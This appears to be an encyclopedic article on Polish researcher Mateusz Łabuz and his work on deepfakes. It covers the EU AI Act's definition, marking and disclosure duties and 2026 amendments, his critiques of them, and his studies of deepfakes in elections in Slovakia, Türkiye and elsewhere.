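# Mateusz Łabuz on deepfakes, the EU AI Act and AI in security policy

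## Łabuz's career and the EU rules on deepfakes

Mateusz Łabuz is a Polish researcher and former diplomat who studies deepfakes, which are images, audio and video made or altered with AI that look or sound authentic. Łabuz heads the International Cybersecurity project at IFSH, the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy. Much of Łabuz's published work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its duties to tell people when a recording is synthetic. Other papers deal with election campaigns and the use of AI in information warfare.

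### Career and publications

Łabuz graduated from Poland's Diplomatic Academy and was a career diplomat at the Foreign Ministry before joining IFSH in November 2024, according to the institute's staff page, *Dr Mateusz Łabuz*. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *Mateusz Łabuz* also lists a period at the Polish Embassy in Berlin. Łabuz co-edited two 2019 ministry publications on the law of armed conflict, one of them a Polish edition of the San Remo Manual on war at sea. Łabuz's doctorate, from Chemnitz University of Technology, was on deepfakes and synthetic media, a broader term for AI-generated content.

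Łabuz also lectures on AI, cybersecurity, fact-checking and disinformation at two universities in Kraków, the Pontifical University of John Paul II and the University of the National Education Commission. He is a non-resident fellow at CEE Digital Democracy Watch in Warsaw, Future Shift Labs in New Delhi and the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish security think tank. His advisory roles include positions on the Hybrid Resilience Board of the Cyberintelligence Institute, in the expert pool of EU CyberNet, and on a task force on children's online safety that the Polish Minister of Justice set up.

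IFSH lists several dozen works, many of them short commentaries in Polish or German. The main ones on deepfakes and information warfare, by year, are:

- 2023: *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, in *Applied Cybersecurity & Internet Governance*.
- 2024: *Deep Fakes and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, in *Policy & Internet*.
- 2024: *On the Way to Deep Fake Democracy?*, with Christopher Nehring, in *European Political Science*.
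- 2024: *Information Apocalypse or Overblown Fears*, with Nehring, in *Politics & Policy*.
- 2024: *The Influence of Deep Fakes on Elections*, with Ferdinand Gehringer and Nehring, for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation.
- 2025: *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, on the AI Act, in *Policy & Internet*.
- 2025: *Non-Consensual Sexualising Deepfakes*, a policy paper with Maria Pawelec.
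- 2025: *Deep Fakes as a Tool of Political Advertising*, with Sławomir Soczyński, in *Technology in Society*.
- 2025: *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes*, with Grażyna Strnad, in *Politics & Policy*.
- 2026: *Toward Transparency of Synthetic Media*, a chapter in the *Handbook of AI-based Media Disruption*.
- 2026: *Are Softfakes Really "Soft"?*, with Pawelec, in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture, and Society*.
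- 2026: *Weaponising Minds*, with Bhairabi Kashyap Deka, for Future Shift Labs.
- 2026: *Memetic Warfare as a Threat to Cognitive Security*, with Katarzyna Mika-Łabuz, in *Prawo i Więź*.
- 2026: *Przed waszą erą* ("Before Your Era"), a book for general readers, in German as *Das Ende der Wirklichkeit* ("The End of Reality").

### What a deepfake is

The word "deepfake" joins "deep learning" and "fake". It spread in late 2017, when a Reddit user of that name posted pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped in. The early face-swapping programs trained a neural network on many pictures of two people. One part of the network, the encoder, learned to reduce either face to a compact description of pose and expression. Two other parts, the decoders, each learned to rebuild one of the faces from that description. Running person A's face through the encoder and the result through person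 B's decoder produced B's face with A's expression. The method needed a good graphics card, some technical skill and many pictures of the target, which is one reason the first victims were mostly celebrities.

Those barriers have largely gone. Consumer services now produce a convincing image from a written request and a photograph or two, or a cloned voice from a short recording. According to *Policy-Paper on sexualising deepfakes* (2025), the University of Tübingen's notice of the paper by Pawelec and Łabuz, anyone can make a deepfake of almost anyone who has put pictures online or sent them privately to the perpetrator.

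The same techniques are now also used in ordinary photography. *Best Take*, a Google feature, swaps faces so that everyone in a group photo is smiling with their eyes open. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) uses this example to examine where legitimate processing ends and a manipulative deepfake begins, a distinction that EU law now also has to make.

### Risk classes, providers and deployers

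The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to risk. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

The highest tier covers a few practices that Article 5 prohibits outright, such as social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the supply or use of AI systems to make sexual deepfakes. High-risk systems come next. These are either safety components of regulated products or systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Companies may sell them only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Annex III also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but this does not ordinarily cover a general video generator, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

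Deepfake tools normally belong to the next class down, informally called "limited risk". EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, uses this term for chatbots and systems that produce deepfakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) instead call them systems "posing transparency risks". The law permits these systems on condition that people are told they are dealing with AI or its products. All other systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, are classed as minimal risk. EU-OSHA estimates that this class contains the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU.

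The transparency duties apply whichever of the four risk classes a system falls into, as the law firm alert Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out. A high-risk system that also generates synthetic video has to satisfy both the high-risk rules and the transparency duties.

Who has to do what depends on two legal roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of official answers to common questions, fills in the edges of both roles:

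- A provider outside the EU comes under the Act if people use the output of its system inside the EU.
- A company that uses an AI system is the deployer. Its employees are not separate deployers, and the company keeps that role even when freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its control.
- A private person who makes a deepfake and spreads it on social media is engaged in a personal activity, which falls outside the Act. The same person becomes a deployer if the activity brings in money on a regular basis or forms part of a trade or freelance occupation.

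### What the law requires

Under Article 3(60), a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and a person would wrongly take it for authentic or truthful. The definition does not include text. The European Commission divides it into three conditions, all of which the content must meet: it must closely resemble its subject, the subject must be "existing", and the content must be capable of deceiving someone about whether it is authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to include people and things that could plausibly exist or have existed.

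The third condition depends on context. A deployer may consider how close the resemblance is, what message the content carries, where it will appear, and what the likely audience expects to see. Special effects in a feature film are therefore unlikely to qualify, since cinema audiences do not take them for records of real events. Recital 134, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, requires a slightly closer resemblance than the article itself does, using the phrase "appreciably resembles".

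Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty covers all such output, not only deepfakes, so providers don't have to judge whether a clip would fool anyone. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The duty does not apply to AI that only assists with standard editing, AI that does not substantially alter the user's input, or uses authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission also excludes source code, short strings of characters, output read only by machines, and intermediate material in closed industrial settings such as film production.

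**Disclosure by the deployer.** Article 50(4) obliges whoever uses an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, and it must reach them no later than their first exposure to the content. The Commission draws a practical consequence: a deployer cannot simply rely on the provider's invisible mark. Two provisions soften the duty. It does not apply where the law authorises the use for fighting crime. Where the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work, the deployer still has to disclose that it exists, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. A satirist thus gets a lighter duty and not a full exemption. (The same paragraph contains a separate rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest, which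 needs no label once it has passed human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.)

A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has assessed as adequate, offers one way to show compliance with both duties.

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties at €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For practices prohibited under Article 5, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended that rule to small mid-caps, the next size of company up, for breaches of the transparency duties but not for prohibited practices. A corporation with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for leaving its output unmarked, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million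 could be fined up to €3 million. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

### When the duties began to apply

The Act took effect in stages, and the EU changed some of the dates shortly before the largest stage was due. The Parliament and the Council signed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose short title is the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. It made one change to the timetable for deepfakes. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 were given until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. According to Recital 38, they needed time to adapt without disrupting the market.

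| Rule | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, including "deep fake" (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking, systems new to the market from 2 August 2026 (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking, systems already on the market (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes (Article 50(4)) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
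| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes (Article 5) | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, Annex III purposes | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Deployers got no extra time. They do not have to label deepfakes from before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages them to do so where they can. Every deepfake duty in the table has applied in full since 2 December 2026. Of the rules listed there, only the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

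### One campaign video, from tool maker to viewer

Suppose that in October 2026 a political party wants a clip in which a rival candidate appears to admit to taking bribes. A campaign staffer uploads two photographs and a voice sample to an online video generator that has been on sale since 2025, types out the confession, and posts the finished clip on a social network. The clip is a deepfake under Article 3(60) of the AI Act because it shows a close likeness of a real person and voters would probably take it for a real recording.

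The company behind the generator is the provider, wherever it is based. Its product was on the market before August, so it does not have to mark the clip in October. From 2 December, it must build marking into the system for every customer. It does not have to give voters a visible label.

The party is the deployer, and its duty has applied since August. It must tell viewers that the confession is artificial by the time they first see the clip, using a label they can read or hear. The staff member has no separate obligation. If the party had instead commissioned an advertising agency that ran the generator under its own authority, the agency would be the deployer. The social network only hosts the clip and has not used the generator, so it owes no label under Article 50(4). Its responsibilities come mainly from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

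A supporter who made the same clip at home, unpaid and on no one's behalf, would not have to disclose the deepfake under the AI Act, although a generator that complies with Article 50(2) would still mark the file. A television satire show that staged the confession as an obvious sketch would have to disclose the deepfake, but could do so in a way that didn't spoil the joke.

The viewer has no obligations and, under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority deals with the party but may have no power over the tool maker. If the company built both the generator and the underlying general-purpose model, only the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can supervise it. The national authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the matter,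 and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act.

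## Łabuz's criticism of the AI Act's deepfake rules

Łabuz started writing about the AI Act's deepfake rules while the EU was still negotiating them. *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) compares the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 with the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023. *Deep fakes and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), subtitled "an important signal or a missed opportunity?", deals with the version that became law. Łabuz did not fully settle on either view. In *Deep Fakes and the AI Act*, a University of Sydney blog post summarising the 2024 paper, Łabuz called the rules a transitional phase and was optimistic about what the EU could build on them, but considered the failure to address sexual deepfakes their biggest shortcoming. The EU has since acted on that criticism and several others.

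### What counts as a deepfake

In 2023 Łabuz split Parliament's draft definition into four tests, all of which a piece of content had to pass:

- Technical: someone made or altered it with AI.
- Typological: it is audio, an image or video.
- Subjective: it depicts persons.
- Effectual: it falsely appears authentic or truthful, and the people in it seem to say or do things they did not say or do.

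In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and briefly pushed down share prices in New York. Although people took it for a real photograph, it was not a deepfake under Parliament's draft because no person in it appeared to say or do anything. Łabuz used the case to argue for a return to the Commission's wording, which also covered objects, places and events. Falsified satellite images and fake pictures of natural disasters, war damage or desecrated religious symbols could cause unrest without showing anyone.

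| Text | Media covered | What the content must show | Pentagon image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, April 2021 | Image, audio, video | Existing persons, objects, places or other entities or events | Covered |
| Parliament's definition, June 2023 | Audio, image, video | Persons appearing to say or do things they did not | Not covered |
| Parliament's disclosure duty, June 2023 | Text, audio, visual | The same, without the person's consent | Not covered |
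| Final Act, 2024 | Image, audio, video | Existing persons, objects, places, entities or events | Covered |

The final Act adopted the broad wording that Łabuz wanted. Parliament had left text out of its definition of deepfakes but included it in its disclosure duty. The final Act removed this inconsistency, and Article 50(4) now contains a separate provision for AI-written text, as Łabuz preferred.

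Parliament had removed the words "to a person" from the phrase about falsely appearing authentic, which Łabuz considered an unambiguous improvement because it widened the range of targets. The final Act restored the words. Content that fools only an algorithm is therefore not a deepfake under the Act, as Kristof Meding and Christoph Sorge point out in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*. The technical test is also weak because a good fake may leave no proof that AI produced it, and Łabuz noted that the definition offers no alternative for such cases.

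The broad wording reintroduced the word "existing". The image of an explosion at the Pentagon is covered because the Pentagon exists, even though the explosion never happened. Coverage is less clear for a video with no recognisable landmark, such as one in which an invented eyewitness describes an invented fire in an unnamed town. On a literal reading, the video resembles no existing person or event, so its maker would not have to label it.

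*A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes* (2025) addresses this gap. Łabuz proposes interpreting the provision by its purpose, with support from the rest of the Act, so that the transparency duties also cover synthetic media showing no identifiable, pre-existing person, object, place or event. The duties are meant to prevent deception, and the eyewitness deceives viewers just as well without a real-life counterpart. Having earlier asked lawmakers to improve their drafts, Łabuz was now telling courts and authorities how to interpret the finished text.

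Célia Zolynski, a law professor in Paris, reaches the same conclusion in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (2026). She argues that the word "events" suggests the rules were meant to cover complete fabrications, and that excluding these would exempt a great deal of misleading content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" broadly for the same purpose, and exclude only plainly unreal content, such as dragons or elephants driving cars.

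Łabuz's reading has therefore prevailed for now, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A company facing a fine could reasonably argue that if "existing" includes everything that might exist, the word excludes little except fantasy, and that it is being fined for something the ordinary meaning of the text does not cover.

In 2023 Łabuz wrote that a deepfake by its nature implies an intent to deceive, but the European Commission says that the test is objective and that the deployer's intention does not matter. The Commission's rule is easier to enforce because an authority only has to look at the content, its context and its likely audience.

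Łabuz worries mainly that the definition will fail to cover some fakes, while Meding and Sorge are concerned with ordinary photographs that it might cover. Some Samsung phones recognise the moon and add texture that the camera could not have captured. Meding and Sorge do not consider the result a deepfake, since it shows the real moon much as people see it, but they would if the phone mistook another object for the moon. Google's Best Take, which swaps faces between shots of the same group, is harder to classify. The shots are taken within about ten seconds, which is long enough for a mood to change. Someone who stopped smiling when the others laughed at a joke at their expense could end up smiling in the finished picture. Meding and Sorge conclude that such a photo may well be a deepfake.

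Meding and Sorge also object to exempting providers from the marking duty when their AI does not substantially alter "the input data". To show the problem, they made two edited versions of a photograph, adding a pistol in one and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. Measured by pixels, both versions differed from the original by exactly the same amount, but only the pistol changed what the picture meant. They would delete this exemption and keep the one for edits that leave the meaning intact.

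The Act still contains both, but the European Commission now looks at the effect on viewers when deciding what is a deepfake. Removing a passer-by, correcting colours or reducing noise will usually be too minor to matter, while heavy AI editing of the background in a news photograph may matter.

### Risk classification

Several critics of the 2021 proposal wanted deepfakes classed as high-risk. They included the Bundesrat, which represents the German federal states, and researchers at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia. In April 2022, two committees of the European Parliament proposed a recital under which some deepfake systems would be classed as high-risk and also be subject to transparency duties.

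Łabuz took the harms seriously but did not want to put all deepfakes in a higher risk class. Deepfakes have legitimate uses in education, healthcare and entertainment, and the same tool can produce a harmless joke or a smear, so the risk depends on purpose and context. Authorities could in theory classify each deepfake by its purpose, but there is far more material than any institution could review. Łabuz therefore proposed keeping deepfakes in the lower class, with transparency duties, and writing narrow exceptions into the law. Sexual deepfakes would be banned, and others that endanger particular people could move to a higher class, for example to give candidates extra protection before an election. Łabuz did not expect much from reclassification alone, because malicious makers ignore the requirements of any class.

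The exception for candidates has not come about in that form. Zolynski reads the Act as classifying election-related deepfakes as high-risk. But that class does not ordinarily include general video generators, even when a campaign uses one to sway voters.

The Commission's 2021 draft listed AI systems that police use to detect deepfakes as high-risk but put deepfakes themselves in a lower class. The European Parliamentary Research Service attributed the difference to the need to protect individuals from state surveillance. Łabuz found this unconvincing and saw no sense in regulating the defence more strictly than the threat. Parliament removed the detection systems from the high-risk list, and the final Act did not restore them.

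The Commission's caution has some merit, because a detector that wrongly declares a recording genuine could help convict an innocent person. Łabuz accepted that any assessment of detection tools' risk should consider their reliability. He also noted that police detectors may still count as high-risk because Annex III includes systems for evaluating the reliability of evidence.

### Labels

Most deepfakes are subject only to transparency duties, so the design of the label matters a great deal. Łabuz proposed a written notice for the entire length of a video, a written notice built into an image, and a spoken notice at least at the beginning and end of an audio clip. One model was S.B. 5152, a Washington State bill on synthetic media in election campaigns. It required the notice's text to be at least as large as any other text in the picture and, in recordings longer than two minutes, a spoken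 notice at least every two minutes.

Łabuz would label a whole recording even if only part of it is fake, so that nobody can use a partial label to mislead. The drawback is that a lightly altered news clip would carry the same notice as a complete fabrication. He also wanted the labels to be simply worded, since the public knew little about deepfakes. In a survey by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, only 15% of respondents could explain what a deepfake was, though 84% wanted deepfakes marked.

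Łabuz called for common standards, which the EU has partly supplied through a code of practice. According to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*, the code gives providers and deployers practical guidance on meeting their duties. Signing it is voluntary, so labels may still differ between deployers.

On whether labels work, Łabuz's main evidence in 2023 was an experiment in the Netherlands by Dobber and colleagues, who put traffic-light labels on videos. Green meant the content was confirmed as true, yellow meant unconfirmed, and red meant it contained false messages. Even these basic labels made viewers significantly more sceptical and affected how credible they found the material. The team also tested how long the labels should stay on screen, and Łabuz wanted more studies of this kind.

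The result does not transfer easily to the AI Act. A red label marks a message as false, so somebody has to check the message first. An Article 50 label marks a recording only as artificial, and its content may still be accurate. More scepticism also does not necessarily improve judgement, because viewers may begin to doubt genuine material too.

Łabuz also cites research finding that people tend to rate a fake news story as more accurate when they see it again, and a label may not undo this effect. Another study he cites, an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick, linked exposure to synthetic political video with greater uncertainty, which may lower trust in the media.

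The design of labels was still under discussion in 2026. A working group at the AI Office asked for input on notices that would be meaningful to users, and Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) supplied a research review, *Understanding AI transparency*. Zolynski raises the concern that a mass of synthetic content could affect public opinion even if every item had a label, whatever its design.

The most basic objection is that people who want to deceive will not label their deepfakes. Łabuz called it irrational to expect hostile states or other malicious actors to comply, and agreed with experts at the Hertie School in Berlin that the Act offered a "false promise of transparent deep fakes". Łabuz still expected the labelling duty to reduce the number of unlabelled deepfakes made by amateurs with simple tools.

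Two later changes to the text help with this. Łabuz had criticised the drafts for putting the whole burden on users of deepfake tools. The final Act also requires providers to mark their systems' output, so software can often identify a file as synthetic even if an amateur leaves off the visible label. Łabuz had also pointed to the lack of sanctions for breaching the transparency duties, and the final Act added fines.

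Neither change does much against a skilled and anonymous opponent. An authority cannot fine someone it cannot identify, and Łabuz regarded enforcement as a bigger problem than missing law. The European Commission says that open-source generators must comply with the marking duty, but the duty does not cover open-source components that are not complete AI systems. A skilled person can therefore use such components to build a generator that does not mark its output.

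In the post for the University of Sydney, Łabuz wrote that the exemption for private users leaves a gap, which online platforms would fill under the Digital Services Act by making users label their AI creations. Under that law, very large platforms may have to mark deepfakes prominently and give users a simple tool to flag them, as measures against systemic risks. This is a weaker guarantee than requiring the person who posts the clip to label it, and it leaves out smaller platforms.

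The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would have narrowed the exemption by requiring a label once private content that "can influence political opinion" appeared on social platforms, according to heise's *AI Transparency*. The final text has no such condition, so the law on this point remains as Łabuz found it in 2024. Gabor's *Labelling deepfakes in terms of EU law* (2025) finds further labelling duties in EU advertising and consumer law, but these apply to businesses, not private individuals.

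Parliament's 2023 draft would have lifted the duty to disclose deepfakes wherever free expression or artistic freedom made this necessary. Łabuz feared that manipulators would pass off their work as a joke, and doubted that satire is as obvious to everyone as the drafters assumed. He proposed applying the same labelling rules to all deepfakes. He argued that a label takes nothing away from an obviously satirical clip, and that a standard label does not violate freedom of speech. Satirists might disagree, since a sketch can depend on viewers briefly wondering whether it is real.

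The final Act's lighter duty for satire is somewhere in between, and the European Commission has kept it narrow. It does not apply if the audience might be unsure what kind of work it is seeing, and content that is both informative and creative needs the standard label. This meets much of Łabuz's concern, but it does not deal with a sketch that someone else cuts out of a comedy programme and reposts without context, because deployers judging whether content will mislead need not consider its spread by third parties beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee.

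### Sexual deepfakes

Labels inform viewers, but deepfakes can harm the people they depict even when no one is fooled. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic video suffers humiliation, anxiety or damage to her career even if the video is labelled "AI-generated" throughout. Łabuz made this point in 2023 and cited estimates that more than 90% of deepfakes online were pornographic. The figures that critics quote rest largely on counts from 2019 to 2023, before synthetic video became common, so the share may be different today, but the argument does not depend on it.

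Łabuz argued that the final Act's failure to address sexual deepfakes showed that lawmakers had concentrated on disinformation and politics. They had not mentioned the victims even in the recitals, where doing so would have been easy. In a master's thesis at Lund University, *To what extent are the transparency obligations of Art. 50(2) and (4)*, Christiansen (2026) agrees that transparency cannot protect people from sexual deepfakes and adds that lawmakers never intended it to.

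The EU first addressed the omission outside the AI Act, in a 2024 directive on violence against women that obliges member states to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes a crime. Łabuz thought that this was only a partial solution. The Commission's 2022 draft of the directive covered only material made available to many people, which would have excluded an image sent to a single employer or relative. Another difficulty is that member states have until 2027 to change their laws. Zolynski notes that France has treated publishing such images as a crime since 2024. Łabuz and Maria Pawelec made recommendations to national and European lawmakers in a 2025 policy paper that includes case studies of Germany and Poland. The University of Tübingen, where Pawelec works, presented the problem as too urgent to wait for the directive's deadline.

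The EU added a ban to the AI Act itself in 2026, though the Commission's proposal of November 2025 had not included one. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced a ban in its negotiating position of March 2026, focusing on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Parliament added an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports the Council's final approval and confirms the new prohibition. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* says the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

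The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it also applies to systems that were not designed for this purpose. This matters because a general image generator can do the same damage as a nudifier app. Cuatrecasas notes that the ban does not cover altering existing material if the change neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown.

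This is close to what Łabuz asked for in 2023, and it addresses the main complaint of 2024. The remaining difference is that Łabuz wanted a ban on making and spreading the deepfakes, while the AI Act bans supplying and using the systems that make them. The Act exempts private users, so national criminal law will generally have to cover cases such as a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate at home. That law may still have gaps in countries that have not yet implemented the 2024 directive.

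## Deepfakes in elections and political advertising

Łabuz thinks politics preoccupied the drafters of the AI Act, but Łabuz's own research on elections found less damage than many journalists had predicted. The main evidence is *On the Way to Deep Fake Democracy?* (2024), a survey of 2023 campaigns by Łabuz and the disinformation researcher Christopher Nehring. They concluded that no deepfake had decided an election, though two might have had a lesser effect. Łabuz's 2023 paper on the AI Act had made stronger claims about deepfakes' influence on results.

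### The survey of 2023 campaigns

Łabuz and Nehring used international election calendars to identify 85 relevant elections in 2023 and 2024. In December 2023 they searched Google in English for "deepfake" together with "election" or the name of a country, and added local media reports where they could. They found the British and French cases by other means. They counted only deepfakes directly linked to a particular election, which excluded political deepfakes in Germany, Israel, Japan and elsewhere. Of the eleven countries that remained, Slovakia, Türkiye and Argentina need a closer look, while the other eight had milder cases.

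| Country | Main examples | Reach or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Attacks on and parodies of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and others | Almost 900,000 views for a fake Hillary Clinton clip |
| United Kingdom | Audio of Keir Starmer swearing at staff | Nearly 1.5 million hits; Labour quickly exposed it |
| Poland | Opposition clip with the prime minister's cloned voice reading leaked emails | Tens of thousands of interactions; critical press |
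| Bulgaria | Video of the prime minister promoting an investment scheme | Major media debunked it |
| Taiwan | Audio of a presidential candidate insulting a rival | Investigators confirmed the forgery |
| India | Narendra Modi singing popular songs; disputed audio of an opposition politician | Millions of views per song; tests of the audio were inconclusive |
| Indonesia | President Joko Widodo singing and speaking Chinese | Over 5 million views for the song, 2 million for the speech |
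| France | A Senate candidate's AI-retouched poster | Criticism of the candidate |

Argentina came closest to mass use of deepfakes. Sergio Massa's presidential campaign generated posters in the style of Soviet propaganda and images of his opponent, Javier Milei, as a zombie. It also circulated a video, marked as AI-generated, in which Milei appeared to explain how a market in human organs might work. Milei answered with images of Massa as a communist leader, which reportedly reached up to 30 million viewers. Supporters on both sides then made their own fakes, and some dismissed real recordings as fake.

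Most of the Argentine images did not imitate reality, so they would fall outside the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. Łabuz and Nehring looked beyond deception and included satire and advertising in their survey because they think these also wear down trust.

Łabuz and Nehring describe their sample as non-representative. A search of mostly English-language news finds widely discussed fakes but misses those that spread in closed chat groups or made only local headlines. It is somewhat reassuring that even the most talked-about cases decided no election, but a fake that influenced voters without attracting news coverage would not have shown up. They also had no method for measuring effects on votes. They looked for a direct and decisive impact, and a shift of one percentage point would be lost in ordinary polling error.

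### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the election by buying votes from the Roma minority. It came out during the 48-hour silence before polling, when Slovak media may not discuss the election. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "decisional checkpoint" for such a moment, when people are about to make an irrevocable choice and a correction may come too late.

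The clip was crude. The International Press Institute (IPI) describes a still image of the two speakers, poor sound and subtitles. Both speakers immediately denied that the conversation had taken place, and several fact-checking organisations confirmed that the clip was fake. Robert Fico's Smer party, which had promised to end military support for Ukraine, won by about five percentage points.

Commentators asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes", partly because they believed that Šimečka had been ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, also write that he lost despite leading in the polls. Łabuz and Nehring report that Smer led most pre-election polls and that Progressive Slovakia did not drop significantly in the last days. The lead that De Nadal and Jančárik go on to discuss was in the exit polls, which voters answer after voting, so a gap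 between those polls and the count can't show that an earlier clip changed anyone's mind. De Nadal and Jančárik give a likelier explanation for the gap, which is that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters.

De Nadal and Jančárik consider it too simple to credit the deepfake with Fico's victory. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed disinformation about election manipulation. But De Nadal and Jančárik also warn against dismissing the clip. It appears to have spread widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, and prominent politicians shared it. It may mainly have confirmed the suspicions of people who already expected fraud.

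*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further and gives the Slovak clip a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, though it describes its analysis as speculative because data are lacking. Even so, *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media*, from February 2026, still uses the clip to illustrate how a recording can "tilt an election by evening".

Łabuz and Nehring's own wording also became stronger. In *The Influence of Deep Fakes on Elections*, Gehringer, Nehring and Łabuz (2024) claim a "measurable effect" in Slovakia and Türkiye, but explain in the same paragraph that the real impact is difficult to measure because there is no suitable method.

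### Muharrem İnce's withdrawal

Muharrem İnce, who was polling at about 5%, left Türkiye's presidential race in May 2023, three days before the vote, while an alleged sex tape was circulating online. Łabuz and Nehring treat the tape as a sexual deepfake and his withdrawal as clear confirmation that it was effective.

The claim that AI was involved comes from İnce. According to The Guardian's *Turkish presidential candidate quits race after release of alleged sex tape* (2023), he called the tape a deepfake that used footage from an Israeli porn site. Meyer (2023), in *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble*, also attributes the claim to İnce, although the headline presents it as fact. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, still describes the material as "allegedly" AI-generated. No published forensic finding appears to show that AI produced the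 tape. İnce may be right that somebody doctored it, but they could have done so with ordinary editing rather than AI.

At a rally during the same campaign, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed a video that seemed to place a leader of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, in an advertisement for the opposition candidate Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW found that somebody had joined two unrelated videos, a clear example of ordinary editing. Łabuz and Nehring acknowledged that the technical nature of this clip was unclear, but they should have been as careful about the tape.

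İnce had also resisted months of calls to stand aside for Kılıçdaroğlu, according to The Telegraph's *The Turkish deepfake porn video could change the future of elections* (2023). Both cases are therefore weak evidence that deepfakes influence elections. The Slovak recording was certainly fake, but nobody has measured its effect, and nobody has shown that a deepfake was the reason İnce left the race in Türkiye.

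### Pollution or apocalypse

Since 2018 journalists and scholars have warned of an "information apocalypse", in which deepfakes destroy the public's ability to tell true from false. Łabuz and Nehring prefer the term "pollution" of the information environment, meaning a gradual loss of trust as fakes accumulate. They object that nobody has said at what point an apocalypse would begin, which makes the prediction hard to test. They also think the warnings themselves can do harm.

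People who keep hearing that any video might be fake may come to trust all videos less, including genuine ones, without necessarily getting better at spotting fakes. False alarms about deepfakes can therefore help cause the distrust they warn about. That distrust makes it easier for a politician to dismiss an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, an advantage that Chesney and Citron named the "liar's dividend".

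People have dismissed genuine images as fakes. In October 2023, internet users falsely accused the Israeli government of faking a photograph of children killed in the Hamas attack, citing detection software as proof. Gehringer and colleagues report that in Germany, politicians and supporters of the far-right AfD falsely claimed that pictures of large demonstrations against racism were AI-generated.

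In the survey's Indian audio recording, Palanivel Thiagarajan, an opposition politician, seemed to accuse his own party of illegal financial dealings. He suggested that the recording was a deepfake, and Łabuz and Nehring think it probably was. But the tests were inconclusive, so voters could not know whether the recording was fake or his denial was false.

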